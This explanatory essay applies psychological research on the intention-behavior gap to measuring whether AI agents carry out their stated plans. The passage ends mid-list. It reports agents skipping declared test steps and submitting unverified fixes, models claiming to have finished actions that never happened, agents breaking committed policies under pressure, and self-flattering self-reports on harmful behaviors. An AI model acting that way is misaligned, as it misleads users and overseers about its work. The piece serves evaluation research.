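# The intention-behavior gap in psychology as a model for measuring whether AI agents do what they say they will do

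## Intentions, plans and behavior in people and in AI agents

The intention-behavior gap is the extent to which people fail to do what they said they intended to do. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often in health research, by asking people what they intend to do and later finding out what they did. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" next to "I intend to exercise three times next week", and then does not exercise at all, adds to the gap. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call such people "inclined abstainers". Some people also exercise without having intended to, but inclined abstainers account for most of the gap.

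AI agents can show a similar mismatch. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running programs, and reading the results. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug. It says it will write a test to reproduce the bug, repair the code, then run the test again. Instead, it edits one file and submits the repair without running any test. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar record. The agent read files for three steps, changed the code at the fourth and submitted, skipping the planned tests before and after the repair. The bug remained. The plan came from the agent's instructions, so the agent failed to follow instructions, which is not quite the same as failing to do what it said it would do.

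Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents do what they say they will do. They could borrow methods from psychologists, who have already identified many errors that can arise in such measurements, instead of inventing their own. Whether those methods suit agents depends on how much an agent's plan has in common with a person's intention.

### What an intention is

Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015) define intentions in *Implementation intentions* as the instructions people give themselves to perform particular behaviors or achieve certain goals. Researchers usually measure intentions by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I intend to do X". Sheeran and Webb distinguish goal intentions, which aim at an outcome ("I intend to get fit"), from behavioral intentions, which aim at an act that serves that outcome ("I intend to run on Monday morning").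 Both kinds have a level, such as the number of runs, and a degree of commitment to that level.

Attitudes, wishes, goals and self-predictions are easy to confuse with intentions. An attitude is a judgment of an act, such as that running is healthy or that it is dull. A wish is a desire without a decision, as when someone would love to be fit but hasn't decided to do anything about it. A goal is an outcome, such as lower blood pressure, which a person may pursue through many different acts. A self-prediction is an estimate of what one will do, and it can contradict an intention held at the same time. A person may sincerely intend to run on Thursday and still expect to stay in if it rains. Questionnaires do not always distinguish these states. For example, "I will exercise three times next week" can express a decision or a forecast.

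Intention owes its place in this research largely to theory. The best-known account is the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In it, three things lead to an intention: the person's attitude to the act, the perceived norm (whether people who matter to them would approve or expect it) and perceived control (how far they believe the act is up to them). Researchers commonly write this as a weighted sum:

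intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × perceived norm + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights from data, and they differ from one behavior to another. Intention then leads to behavior. Perceived control also affects behavior directly, because someone who rightly believes that the gym is too far away will often fail to get there even with a firm intention to go. Attitude and norm affect behavior only through intention. A person who thinks well of running, and whose friends all run, will run only if those facts lead them to intend to run.

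Sheeran and Webb report that intention predicts behavior better than attitudes, norms, perceived risk or personality do. But studies do not consistently find the expected stronger link between intention and behavior among people who feel in control. Sheeran and Webb suggest this may be because people overestimate how hard things are.

The methods researchers used to test the theory might transfer to AI agents, even if its claim about what causes human action does not. Using these methods doesn't require finding attitudes or norms inside a language model.

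### Reading r and d

Research on people and research on AI agents both use the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. For example, a study might ask a hundred people to rate their intention to exercise from 1 to 7, then count their exercise sessions over the following week. To calculate r, the researchers convert each rating and each count into its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. They then multiply each person's two converted scores, and r is the average of the hundred products. If people with above-average intentions also tend to exercise more than average, most products are positive and so is r. When the two measures are plotted against each other, an r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an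 r of 0 means a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so the pooled correlation of 0.53 that Sheeran and Webb cite for people corresponds to about 28%.

r can be high even when people don't do what they say. If everyone completed exactly one session fewer than they intended, r would be 1 even though everyone fell short. r also can't measure how well statements predict behavior when the statements are all alike. For example, in the 2026 paper *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, a judge model scored how firmly each AI agent committed beforehand to complying with its policies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every run scored at least 4. Under pressure, between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs then broke the commitment, depending on the model. Most runs kept the commitment,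 but the statements were useless for predicting which ones would break it. A more specific question might have drawn more varied answers, but the experiment did not include one.

The standardized difference, d, compares two groups, typically in an experiment. Researchers try to strengthen one group's intentions, leave the other group alone, and divide the difference in average behavior by the standard deviation. If weekly exercise has a standard deviation of two sessions, a d of 0.36 means a difference of about 0.7 sessions. If exercise follows a bell curve in both groups, the average member of the more active group exercises more than about 64% of the other group. This is different from measuring how well intention predicts behavior, which, as Sheeran and Webb point out, does not show how much behavior would change if someone changed the intention.

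### What an agent does and what it writes

Much of the evidence about agents comes from trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, actions and results on one task. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) treats a trajectory as a series of rounds, each with three parts: a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action (such as running a test) and a result (such as the test's output). Two of the three repair agents in the study averaged about 30 rounds per task. Trajectories can show mismatches between thoughts and actions. One agent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but proposed an empty edit instead. A correct patch had been available at round 6, but the agent continued until round 38.

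An agent's context is the text the model can see when it produces its next output. A plan can steer a later action only if it is still in the context in some form, or if the model would arrive at the same plan again. Liu and colleagues suspect that plans lose influence as error messages, file contents and old reasoning accumulate around them, and they found that re-inserting the plan every five steps improved success rates. The default setup in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) left a model's earlier private reasoning out of its later context, so at the next step the model could no longer see anything it had worked out only there.

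The statements that researchers compare with behavior come in four kinds.

The simplest statement a model can make about its behavior is an answer about what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models for such answers across nine behavioral evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the answers with measured rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their answers correlated with their behavior at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. These self-reports resemble a person's prediction about themselves more than an intention, because the model has no task under way and nothing yet to decide.

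A plan can also appear in private reasoning, the working text that many models write before they act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model as it moved through a small grid containing a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A sentence that reads like the moment of decision may therefore come well after it. The text still influenced the choice. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. These results come from only one model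 in one toy environment.

Announcements to other people are the third kind. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied replies such as "I'll remind you at 9 am" from agents that had a reminder tool. Four small open-weight models (models anyone can download) failed to call the tool for 7.6% of the promises that required it. Tang and colleagues did not count remarks that only describe what the agent is about to do, such as "let me check that" just before it checks.

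Finally, an agent may write a list of task steps and keep it in context while it works. One list in Oota and colleagues' household simulation had six steps: go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent did all six in order. But on three of the four sets of tasks, only 12% to 45% of trajectories kept every checkable step in the declared order, depending on the model and the tasks. This standard is strict, since a single skipped step counts as failure.

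Announcements and step lists come closest to a behavioral intention, because they name acts in a task the agent has actually taken on. A figure measured for one kind of statement may not hold for another, so the correlation of 0.04 for hypothetical answers is not evidence that step lists predict behavior poorly.

A "stated plan" is text in which an agent sets out, before acting, what it will do. The term implies nothing about inner states. The log contains both the plan and the actions, so people can count the same matches whether or not they think models have intentions. Other researchers also use terms like this without making claims about inner states. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models profess with the actions they select, and notes in a footnote that it uses "values" and "actions" as constructs for measurement and does not mean to portray models as humanlike.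 Okcu and colleagues likewise define "commitment" as the point after which the forced choice no longer changes.

The neutral term "stated plan" changes how a gap can be explained. Psychologists treat a questionnaire answer as an imperfect sign of an underlying intention, so a gap may mean that the person failed to act on the intention or that the questionnaire measured it badly. A stated plan is only the text. If an agent's actions depart from it, researchers can't explain the gap by supposing that the real plan was different without saying what a real plan would be.

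### The argument for borrowing the human methods

Studies of people and tests of agents both pair an earlier statement with a later act. The known errors in the human studies arise from that pairing, not from human psychology, so the remedies also apply to tests of agents.

The argument that an apparent gap between intention and behavior can come from a faulty comparison is somewhat persuasive, though each of its steps could be wrong. If a researcher asks people whether they intend to get more exercise but then counts only gym visits, a keen swimmer will wrongly appear to have failed. A scorer would make the same mistake if an agent wrote "test the fix" and the scorer recognized only one test command.

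Some statements have no later act to pair with them. A chatbot that has no tools and runs only when the user writes cannot send a reminder at 9 am. Tang and colleagues call a promise to do so an empty commitment, because it was impossible to keep when the agent made it. In 45.9% of replies, their four small models, with no tools available, either made such a promise or claimed to have finished an action that never happened. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. A tester could screen out impossible promises first, then pair the rest with what the agent later did.

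The timing that Okcu and colleagues found is harder to screen out. If a model makes its choice before the text commits to it, the statement still comes before the act but may only report a decision already made. This hardly affects how well the statement predicts the action, but it matters a good deal to someone who hopes that the plan controls the action. Human studies also take for granted that people's statements about themselves describe them in particular, and a model's statements about itself may not be specific to that model. When Blandfort and Pawar averaged other models' answers about themselves, the average predicted a model's behavior better than the model's own answers did, at 0.35 against 0.24, although averaging removes noise and probably explains some of that advantage.

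Some sources of error may well depend on human minds. Asking people about a behavior can change it, perhaps because the question appeals to their conscience. A plan can change an AI agent's behavior more directly, because it stays in the context and becomes input for every later output. Measuring either effect requires a comparison group without the question or the plan, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equally large. Flattering self-reports, however, occur in both people and models. On harmful behaviors, Blandfort and Pawar's models gave rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A remedy that removes this bias might work for both, even if the causes have nothing in common.

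Even if people and agents make the same error, the same remedy might not work for both. Sheeran and Webb conclude that stability is the best sign that someone will carry out an intention, and researchers measure it by asking the same person about the intention at two different times. With an agent, a tester can ask again later in the same run, when the context has changed, or restart the model from an identical context and let the randomness in its output produce a different plan. Neither is clearly equivalent to asking a person a month later whether they still intend to go running.

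## How well human intentions predict behavior

People who say they intend to do something are much more likely to do it than people who say they don't, but in several areas of health about half of those who intend to act do not. The evidence comes from prospective studies, which measure intention first and behavior later. If a questionnaire measured both on the same day, the only behavior it could record would be what people had done before they stated their intention.

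### The pooled correlations

The correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier comes from Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), which pooled ten meta-analyses. Together they covered 422 studies and 82,107 people, according to a chapter by Sheeran, Milne and colleagues in Conner and Norman's *Predicting Health Behaviour* (2005).

Other estimates are lower. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, collected 185 tests of the theory published by the end of 1997. Many examined only where intentions come from, but 48 provided a correlation between intention and later behavior, and those correlations averaged 0.47. McEachan and colleagues (2011) looked only at health behaviors and found an average correlation of 0.40 across 237 tests. The latest synthesis, Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (2025), averages six meta-analyses covering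 465 studies and reports 0.42. Just over half of those studies come from McEachan and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the new average was bound to be close to theirs.

Some of the spread comes from differences between behaviors. The correlations in the six meta-analyses range from 0.40 for health behaviors in general to 0.58 for driving, with exercise at 0.42. Differences in method probably matter too. Armitage and Conner point out that a 1988 meta-analysis had treated two groups of participants as 18 independent tests. Any double counting in earlier meta-analyses carries over when they are pooled, although it is unclear how much this affected the pooled figure of 0.53.

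Measurement error lowers a correlation because an unreliable questionnaire obscures real differences between people. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that correcting for this error raised McEachan and colleagues' average correlation between intention and behavior only from 0.40 to 0.43, so it explains little of the gap. Most of the studies relied on people's own reports of what they had done, which tends to make the correlation look stronger than it is.

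Armitage and Conner included only published studies, and journals may prefer positive results. They calculated that it would take more than 26,000 studies with null results to overturn their finding, so the link between intention and behavior is very unlikely to be an illusion. The correlation of 0.47 could still be too high, since a few dozen unpublished studies with weak results would be enough to pull the average down.

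The averages also combine studies that asked different questions. When Armitage and Conner sorted studies by wording, 20 used only items like "I intend to do X", 40 used self-predictions such as "How likely is it that you will do X?", 6 asked what people wanted to do, and 88 mixed these types. Wants predicted behavior worst. Intentions predicted it slightly better than self-predictions did, whereas the 1988 meta-analysis had found self-predictions ahead by 0.57 to 0.49. Deciding to do something is different in principle from forecasting that you will do it, but neither measure has consistently predicted behavior better than the other.

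### What 0.53 means in cases

Suppose half of a group say they intend to act, the other half say they don't, and half of the whole group later act. In this case, r is the share of intenders who act minus the share of non-intenders who act. The two shares must add up to 100% for half of the group to act, so the share of intenders who act is (1 + r) / 2. If r is 0.53, about 76% of intenders and 24% of non-intenders act. Predictions based on stated intentions would therefore be right about three times in four, compared with about half the time for random guesses.

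| Meta-analysis | Studies or tests | r | Variation explained (r²) | Intenders who act, if half intend and half act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 422 | 0.53 | 28% | 76.5% |
| Armitage and Conner | 48 | 0.47 | 22% | 73.5% |
| Conner and Norman (2025) | 465 | 0.42 | 18% | 71% |
| McEachan and colleagues | 237 | 0.40 | 16% | 70% |

The conversion assumes that both measures are yes-or-no and split evenly, but many studies use scales with several points. If intention and behavior both follow bell curves and a researcher cuts each scale at its midpoint, an r of 0.53 gives 68% and 32% rather than 76% and 24%. Uneven splits cause a bigger problem because they change which kind of error people make.

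### Intenders who do not act

In 1998, Orbell and Sheeran sorted people into four groups by whether they had intended to act and whether they did. Behavior didn't match intention in two of the groups, the inclined abstainers described earlier and disinclined actors, who acted without having intended to. The other two groups were inclined actors, who intended to act and did, and disinclined abstainers, who neither intended to act nor acted.

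*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled 10 studies, with 3,899 people in total, to fill in this table for exercise. The percentages are shares of all participants and add up to slightly more than 100%.

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended to act** | 42% (inclined actors) | 36% (inclined abstainers) |
| **Did not intend to act** | 2% (disinclined actors) | 21% (disinclined abstainers) |

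The intention-behavior gap is usually reported as the percentage of intenders who fail to act. In Rhodes and de Bruijn's results, this was 36 of every 78 intenders, or 46%, although their statement of what the study adds gives 48%. In 2023, researchers pooled 25 samples with 29,600 people and found a similar figure of 47.6%. These intenders who did not act, called inclined abstainers, made up 33% of everyone in the samples. Sheeran had earlier found much the same across exercise, condom use and cancer screening, where a median of 47% of intenders did not act and only 7% of non-intenders acted.

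Most mismatches are inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but don't, largely because many more people intend to act than do. In Rhodes and de Bruijn's table, 78% of people intended to be active enough and 44% were. Even if every active person had intended to be, 34% of the sample would still have intended to be active and failed. The actual figure was 36%, only slightly higher. Exercise, condom use and screening all take some effort or planning, so people seldom do them without intending to, while agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire takes little effort. For something people do easily and without thinking, such as snacking, more of the mismatches might come from people who never intended to act.

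The same table shows that r gives little information about which error is more common, intenders failing to act or non-intenders acting. Treating both answers as yes-or-no gives an r of 0.38, close to McEachan and colleagues' average. The even-split formula would turn 0.38 into 69% of intenders and 31% of non-intenders acting, but the actual figures were 54% and 9%. A doctor who relied on the formula would greatly overestimate how many patients in each group would act.

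Researchers therefore use "the gap" for two different quantities, as *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some mean the variation in behavior that intention does not explain, typically more than 70%. Others mean the share of people who don't do what they intended, a little under half. The two quantities are not interchangeable, as the earlier example of people who all fell one session short illustrates.

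Studies of AI agents also use different measures. Blandfort and Pawar's 0.24 for models' self-reports is a correlation, while Tang and colleagues' 7.6% is the share of promises that small models failed to back with the necessary tool call. The difference between that 7.6% and the 46% for people doesn't show that small language models are more dependable, because the models only had to call a tool, while the people had to exercise enough to meet public health guidelines.

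Counting failures has its own weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as acting. The table in *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* sorts people by whether they intended to do a set amount and whether they did it. If that amount is five sessions, a person who planned five and did four is in the same cell as a person who planned five and did none. Rhodes and de Bruijn limited this problem by using the public health guidelines as their threshold. Missing the guidelines matters for health in a way that exercising five times instead of six does not.

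Researchers have asked inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but don't, why they didn't act. In a study of breast self-examination that Sheeran, Milne and colleagues describe, 70% of the women who failed to carry out their intention to examine themselves said they forgot. In a study of exercise, 45% of those who failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy. People gave these explanations after the fact, and some may have said they forgot because it is an easy excuse. If the explanations are roughly right, though, many of these people never decided against acting. They didn't remember their intention at the right moment, or other things got in the way.

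### When intentions predict better

Intentions predict behavior much better for some people than for others, and the largest known difference is between people with stable intentions and people with unstable ones. Conner and Norman's 2022 article cites an analysis of seven studies in which the correlation between intention and physical activity was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones, so intention explained 36% of the variation in activity in the first group and 7% in the second. A review of factors that might affect the link between intention and physical activity found that stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests, one of the most consistent results in the review.

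An intention can only guide behavior while the person still holds it, so part of the measured gap comes from people changing their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Someone who decides in January to run every week, drops the idea in February and doesn't run in March is counted as failing to act on their intention, even though they no longer intended to run. A single questionnaire in January can't distinguish this person from someone who still meant to run in March and didn't. The same problem arises when an AI agent revises its plan halfway through a task.

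A short delay between the question and the act should help for the same reason, since it leaves less time for an intention to change. Jekauc and colleagues cite two studies that tracked intentions to exercise over short intervals. In one, about half of the variation was within individuals over time rather than between people. In the other, which measured intentions daily, the share was 71%. An answer from Monday may therefore be a poor guide to what someone intends on Thursday. Intentions that last can still predict behavior after a long delay. In a study of healthy eating, intentions that had stayed stable over six months better predicted how people's eating had changed six years later.

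These daily swings also limit what we can infer about one person from a correlation across a group. People with firmer intentions may exercise more than people with weaker ones, even if how much each person exercises in a given week has little to do with what they intended that week. Someone who cycles to work out of habit, for example, will cycle even in weeks when they don't feel especially determined to. Jekauc and colleagues argue that psychologists have often defined the gap as something that happens within a person but measured it by comparing people. Anyone testing AI agents has a similar choice between comparing different models and comparing many runs of the same model.

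Strength is harder to define, because a "strong" intention can mean an extreme answer on the scale or an intention that the person feels certain about and considers important. A study of eight Covid-19 precautions, such as wearing a mask in public, measured strength by combining certainty and importance with moral conviction, knowledge and how much thought people had given the matter. Over two months, people with stronger intentions were more likely to change their behavior as they intended. However, Conner and Norman's 2025 review reports that the effect of strength was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how stable the intention was, how highly the person ranked it and how much it conflicted with their other intentions. Strong intentions seem to predict behavior better because people keep them and prioritize them.

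Whether people act on an intention depends partly on how they prioritize it against their other goals. Conflict with other goals significantly weakened the link between intention and physical activity in 6 of 9 tests. In a separate study, people who prioritized one or two of the things they already intended to do did more of those and no less of the rest.

Even people who report the strongest intentions sometimes fail to act. *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports four studies of people who had all given the most extreme intention scores, on behaviors ranging from bowel screening to physical activity. Because their scores were the same, the scores could not distinguish those who acted from those who didn't, just as firm commitments could not distinguish the agents that kept their policies from those that broke them. Conner and Norman therefore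 looked at attitudes, norms, perceived control and past behavior.

Perceived control does not consistently strengthen the link between intention and behavior. Armitage and Conner found that intention predicted behavior better among people who felt more in control in 9 of 19 tests. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues later found, in studies of health behavior, that the slope linking intention to behavior was 0.555 where perceived control was high and 0.423 where it was low. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

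People can feel in control of a behavior without actually being in control of it. In studies of low-fat diets and exercise that Sheeran, Milne and colleagues describe, researchers estimated actual control by asking people afterward how difficult the behavior had been. Intentions predicted behavior only among people who had actual control by this measure. The researchers checked whether people who failed were calling the behavior difficult to excuse themselves, and concluded that the answers were not just excuses. Several studies also find that intentions predict behavior less well among people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to act on them, although the results differ with the measure of deprivation.

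For an AI agent, actual control is easier to check, because a tester usually knows whether the agent had the tool it needed.

### Is a moderate correlation good or poor?

Researchers who agree on the numbers describe them very differently. Most of them follow the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, in which an r of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large, so Sheeran and Webb call 0.53 "large". But Cohen meant "medium" to approximate the average effect across a variety of research fields. A "large" correlation is therefore large by the standards of such research, where most things predict behavior badly. Attitudes, for example, correlate with behavior at only 0.30 across the 426 studies that Conner and Norman averaged in 2025.

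A clinic deciding how many appointments to offer needs to know how many of the people who say they will come will turn up, which that comparison doesn't show. For health behaviors, the answer may be about half. Sheeran, Milne and colleagues describe intentions as "good" predictors and, a page later, note that barely more than half of intenders act. Both statements are fair, because intentions are good for ranking people by how likely they are to act but poor for predicting what any one intender will do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments on changing people's intentions, in which behavior shifted much less than intentions did.

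In a 2014 editorial, "Time to retire the theory of planned behaviour", Sniehotta, Presseau and Araújo-Soares agreed with earlier critics that the theory does nothing to explain inclined abstainers. Their main complaint was that some of its claims are "patently false", rather than that it explains too little variation. One such claim is that attitudes and norms affect behavior only through intention, but people's beliefs often predict their behavior even when researchers control for their intentions.

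The pooled data give this objection some support. In Conner and Norman's 2025 averages, the correlation between attitude and behavior falls from 0.30 to 0.12 once intention is held constant, whereas the theory implies it should fall to zero. But 0.12 is small, and some correlation would remain even if the theory were right, because questionnaires measure intention imperfectly and attitude would account for part of what they miss. When the analysis predicts change in behavior rather than behavior itself, the remainder shrinks to 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. On this evidence, the claim is a good approximation but may well be false if taken strictly.

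The journal that ran the editorial later published ten commentaries on it. Ajzen (2015), in *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, rejected the call to retire the theory, and Conner (2014), in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour*, wanted to add to it instead. An article in The Psychologist argues that when attempts to change behavior with the theory fail, the cause is often how researchers used it. The article also acknowledges that if every disappointing result can be blamed on poor methods, no result could count against the theory.

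That danger seems more serious than the size of the correlation, and it applies equally to tests of AI agents. When an agent departs from its plan, a tester can nearly always argue that the plan was vague or the scoring too strict. The tester can guard against this by deciding before the test which departures will count as failures. Even if psychologists abandoned the theory, people's intentions would still correlate with their behavior at between 0.40 and 0.53.

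## Matching the statement to the act it is meant to predict

A weak correlation between what people say and what they do can mean that the researcher asked about one thing, such as exercise, and counted another, such as gym visits. In 1977, Ajzen and fellow psychologist Martin Fishbein reviewed about a hundred studies of attitudes and behavior with this problem in mind. Attitudes usually predicted behavior well when the question closely matched the act, but most studies with a poor match found no significant link.

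### Compatibility

Compatibility is the match between a statement and an act in four respects: the action, its target, its context and its time.

| | A person's intention | An AI agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Book | Run |
| **Target** | A bowel-screening appointment | The tests for the login page |
| **Context** | At the local clinic | In the project's own test environment |
| **Time** | This month | After the repair and before submitting |

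"I intend to look after my health" doesn't specify an action, target, context or time, and neither does an agent's promise to "work carefully". A researcher could therefore count almost any later act as consistent or inconsistent with either statement.

In the best-known demonstration, *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to contraception at several levels of detail, then found out who used the contraceptive pill over the next two years.

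| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

Answers to the broadest question explained less than 1% of the variation in pill use, and answers to the narrowest explained about a third. A woman can approve of birth control and use another method, or approve of it and be trying for a baby, so her general attitude is a poor predictor of whether she takes the pill. Most of the improvement came from asking about the pill specifically, and then about using it. Specifying the two-year period made little difference. The questions measured attitudes rather than intentions, but the same reasoning applies to both.

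In 1995, Stephen Kraus pooled eight studies that varied how closely the attitude measured matched the behavior, while keeping everything else the same. On average, attitudes toward the specific act correlated with behavior at 0.54, while general attitudes correlated at 0.13.

Broad statements can still predict behavior if the measure of behavior is equally broad. Fishbein and Ajzen showed in 1974 that attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly but predicted the total across many such acts much better. Someone who is religious may not sing in a choir or give to a church, but will probably do more things of this kind than someone who isn't religious. An agent's promise to work carefully might similarly predict how many sensible precautions it takes over a whole task, even if the promise doesn't predict whether the agent runs one particular test.

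The answer to a narrow question predicts one act well but may reveal nothing about other acts. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will respect users' privacy in general can't ask about every possible situation in advance.

### LaPiere's letters and Campbell's reply

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask each place whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

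Many psychologists took this as proof that attitudes don't guide behavior, but the compatibility between the question and the behavior was poor. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met one couple, traveling with a white American professor. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. The letter was sent after the visit, so the answers couldn't have predicted the staff's behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that the study has been misread, and that LaPiere had found a discrepancy between what a questionnaire measures and people's true attitudes, meaning their tendency to act in a certain way.

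The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a different answer in 1963. Turning a couple away to their faces is much harder than writing "no" on a form. A mildly prejudiced hotelkeeper might refuse on paper but not in person, just as someone can clear a low hurdle and fail at a high one. On this view, a hotelkeeper who refuses Chinese guests on paper and then welcomes them in person is being consistent. It would be a contradiction to accept them on paper, where refusing is easy, and then refuse them in person, where it is hard.

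Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop this into a theory in which a strong enough attitude makes up for the costs of an act. In its usual mathematical form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − cost

Here p is the probability that the person performs the act, so the left side is the log odds. Each act has its own difficulty, and the same attitude motivates all of them.

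In LaPiere's study, the odds of refusing by letter were 118 to 10, or about 12 to 1, while the odds of refusing in person were 1 to 250. If every establishment was equally prejudiced, the extra difficulty of refusing in person must have cut the odds by a factor of about 3,000. That is possible, since few people like to make a scene in front of other customers. But nobody measured the difficulty separately, and if researchers infer it from the same gap they want to explain, the theory can explain a gap of any size.

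Campbell's claim about order is easier to test, because it implies that people who do the hard thing will nearly always have also done the easy thing. Rhodes and de Bruijn's results on exercise fit this claim, since hardly anyone was active without having intended to be. LaPiere's study can't test the claim, because a single refusal in person is too few to compare with the letters.

Two acts can be consistent without one being a good predictor of the other. Even if Campbell was right, the letters were useless as forecasts. Chinese travelers who relied on the letters would have avoided nearly every place that would have served them.

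An AI agent can write "run the full test suite" in a few words, but doing it may take dozens of actions and a lot of debugging. A tester can measure this difficulty separately by instructing other runs of the same agent to carry out the step and recording how often they succeed. If they usually do, difficulty is a poor explanation for why the agent skips the step when it appears in its own plan.

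### Statistical reasons for a low correlation

In 1998, the psychologist Stephen Sutton listed reasons why studies find only moderate correlations between intention and behavior. People may change their minds, or answer a questionnaire about something they haven't thought about yet. The intention measured may also not closely match the behavior measured, a problem called poor compatibility. Other reasons are statistical, and can lower the correlation even if people act on their intentions just as often.

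One problem is measuring intention and behavior on different scales. Suppose a researcher asks people to rate how strongly they intend to exercise, then counts their sessions. Someone determined to go once a week gives the top rating and goes once. Someone who half intends to go four times gives a middling rating and goes three times. Both did roughly what they intended, but the person with the stronger intention exercised less. Asking "How many times do you intend to exercise?" avoids this problem.

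Even when questions about intention and behavior match, they can have different numbers of possible answers. Suppose intention scores lie on a continuous scale and follow a bell curve, while behavior is recorded as yes or no. If everyone above some point on the scale acts and nobody below it does, intention determines behavior completely, but the correlation r is only 0.80 if half of the people act and 0.58 if one in ten do.

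When intention and behavior are both measured as yes or no, the correlation between them (r) can reach 1 only if the same number of people intend and act. Many more of Rhodes and de Bruijn's participants intended to be active than actually were, so r could not have exceeded about 0.47, and the observed 0.38 was fairly close to that maximum. Correcting for this limit as if it were an error would be a mistake, because the surplus of people who intended to be active is part of the gap.

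A restricted range also lowers r. If a study recruits only keen exercisers, their intentions barely differ, and small differences predict little. Let u be the spread of intentions in the sample divided by the spread in the whole population. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, then:

r in the sample = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.60 in the population, it falls to 0.35 in a sample with half the usual spread. The AI agents described earlier are an extreme case of reduced spread because they all committed firmly to their policies.

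Finally, measures can be unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, from 0 to 1. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the statement × reliability of the behavior measure)

Suppose the true correlation between intention and behavior is 0.60, the intention questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the record of behavior has a reliability of 0.70. The square root of 0.80 × 0.70 is about 0.75, so the observed correlation will be about 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. That is a quarter lower than the true correlation, and the variation explained falls from 36% to 20%.

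Researchers can divide by the same square root to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate depends on accurate reliabilities. Someone who guessed 0.50 for both measures would "correct" the same 0.45 to 0.90. In practice the correction is often small. The earlier correction for health behaviors, from 0.40 to 0.43, implies much more reliable measures than those in this example.

### Asking language models about a specific behavior

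*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of compatibility to 11 language models. Earlier research had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires hardly predicted their behavior. Most of those studies measured the Big Five, broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that predict specific acts weakly even in people. The weak prediction might therefore have been due to the questionnaires rather than the models.

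Kocielnik and colleagues compared a standard Big Five questionnaire with questions based on the theory of planned behavior. One Big Five item, for example, asks whether the model sees itself as talkative. The planned-behavior questions each name a strategy and a task. One asks whether the model intends to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds of a card game. The questions covered four tasks, with two strategies for each.

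- **Risk-taking:** In each round of a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card added points, but a loss card wiped out the round's gains. The strategies were loss-averse and gain-seeking.
- **Sycophancy** (going along with the user's opinion): The model judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged them again after the user suggested the opposite answer. The strategies were to judge independently and to defer when uncertain.
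- **Honesty:** The model answered 30 knowledge questions and rated its confidence twice. The strategies were to match confidence to accuracy and to keep it stable.
- **Implicit bias:** The model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" under the names of two social groups. The strategies were unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting.

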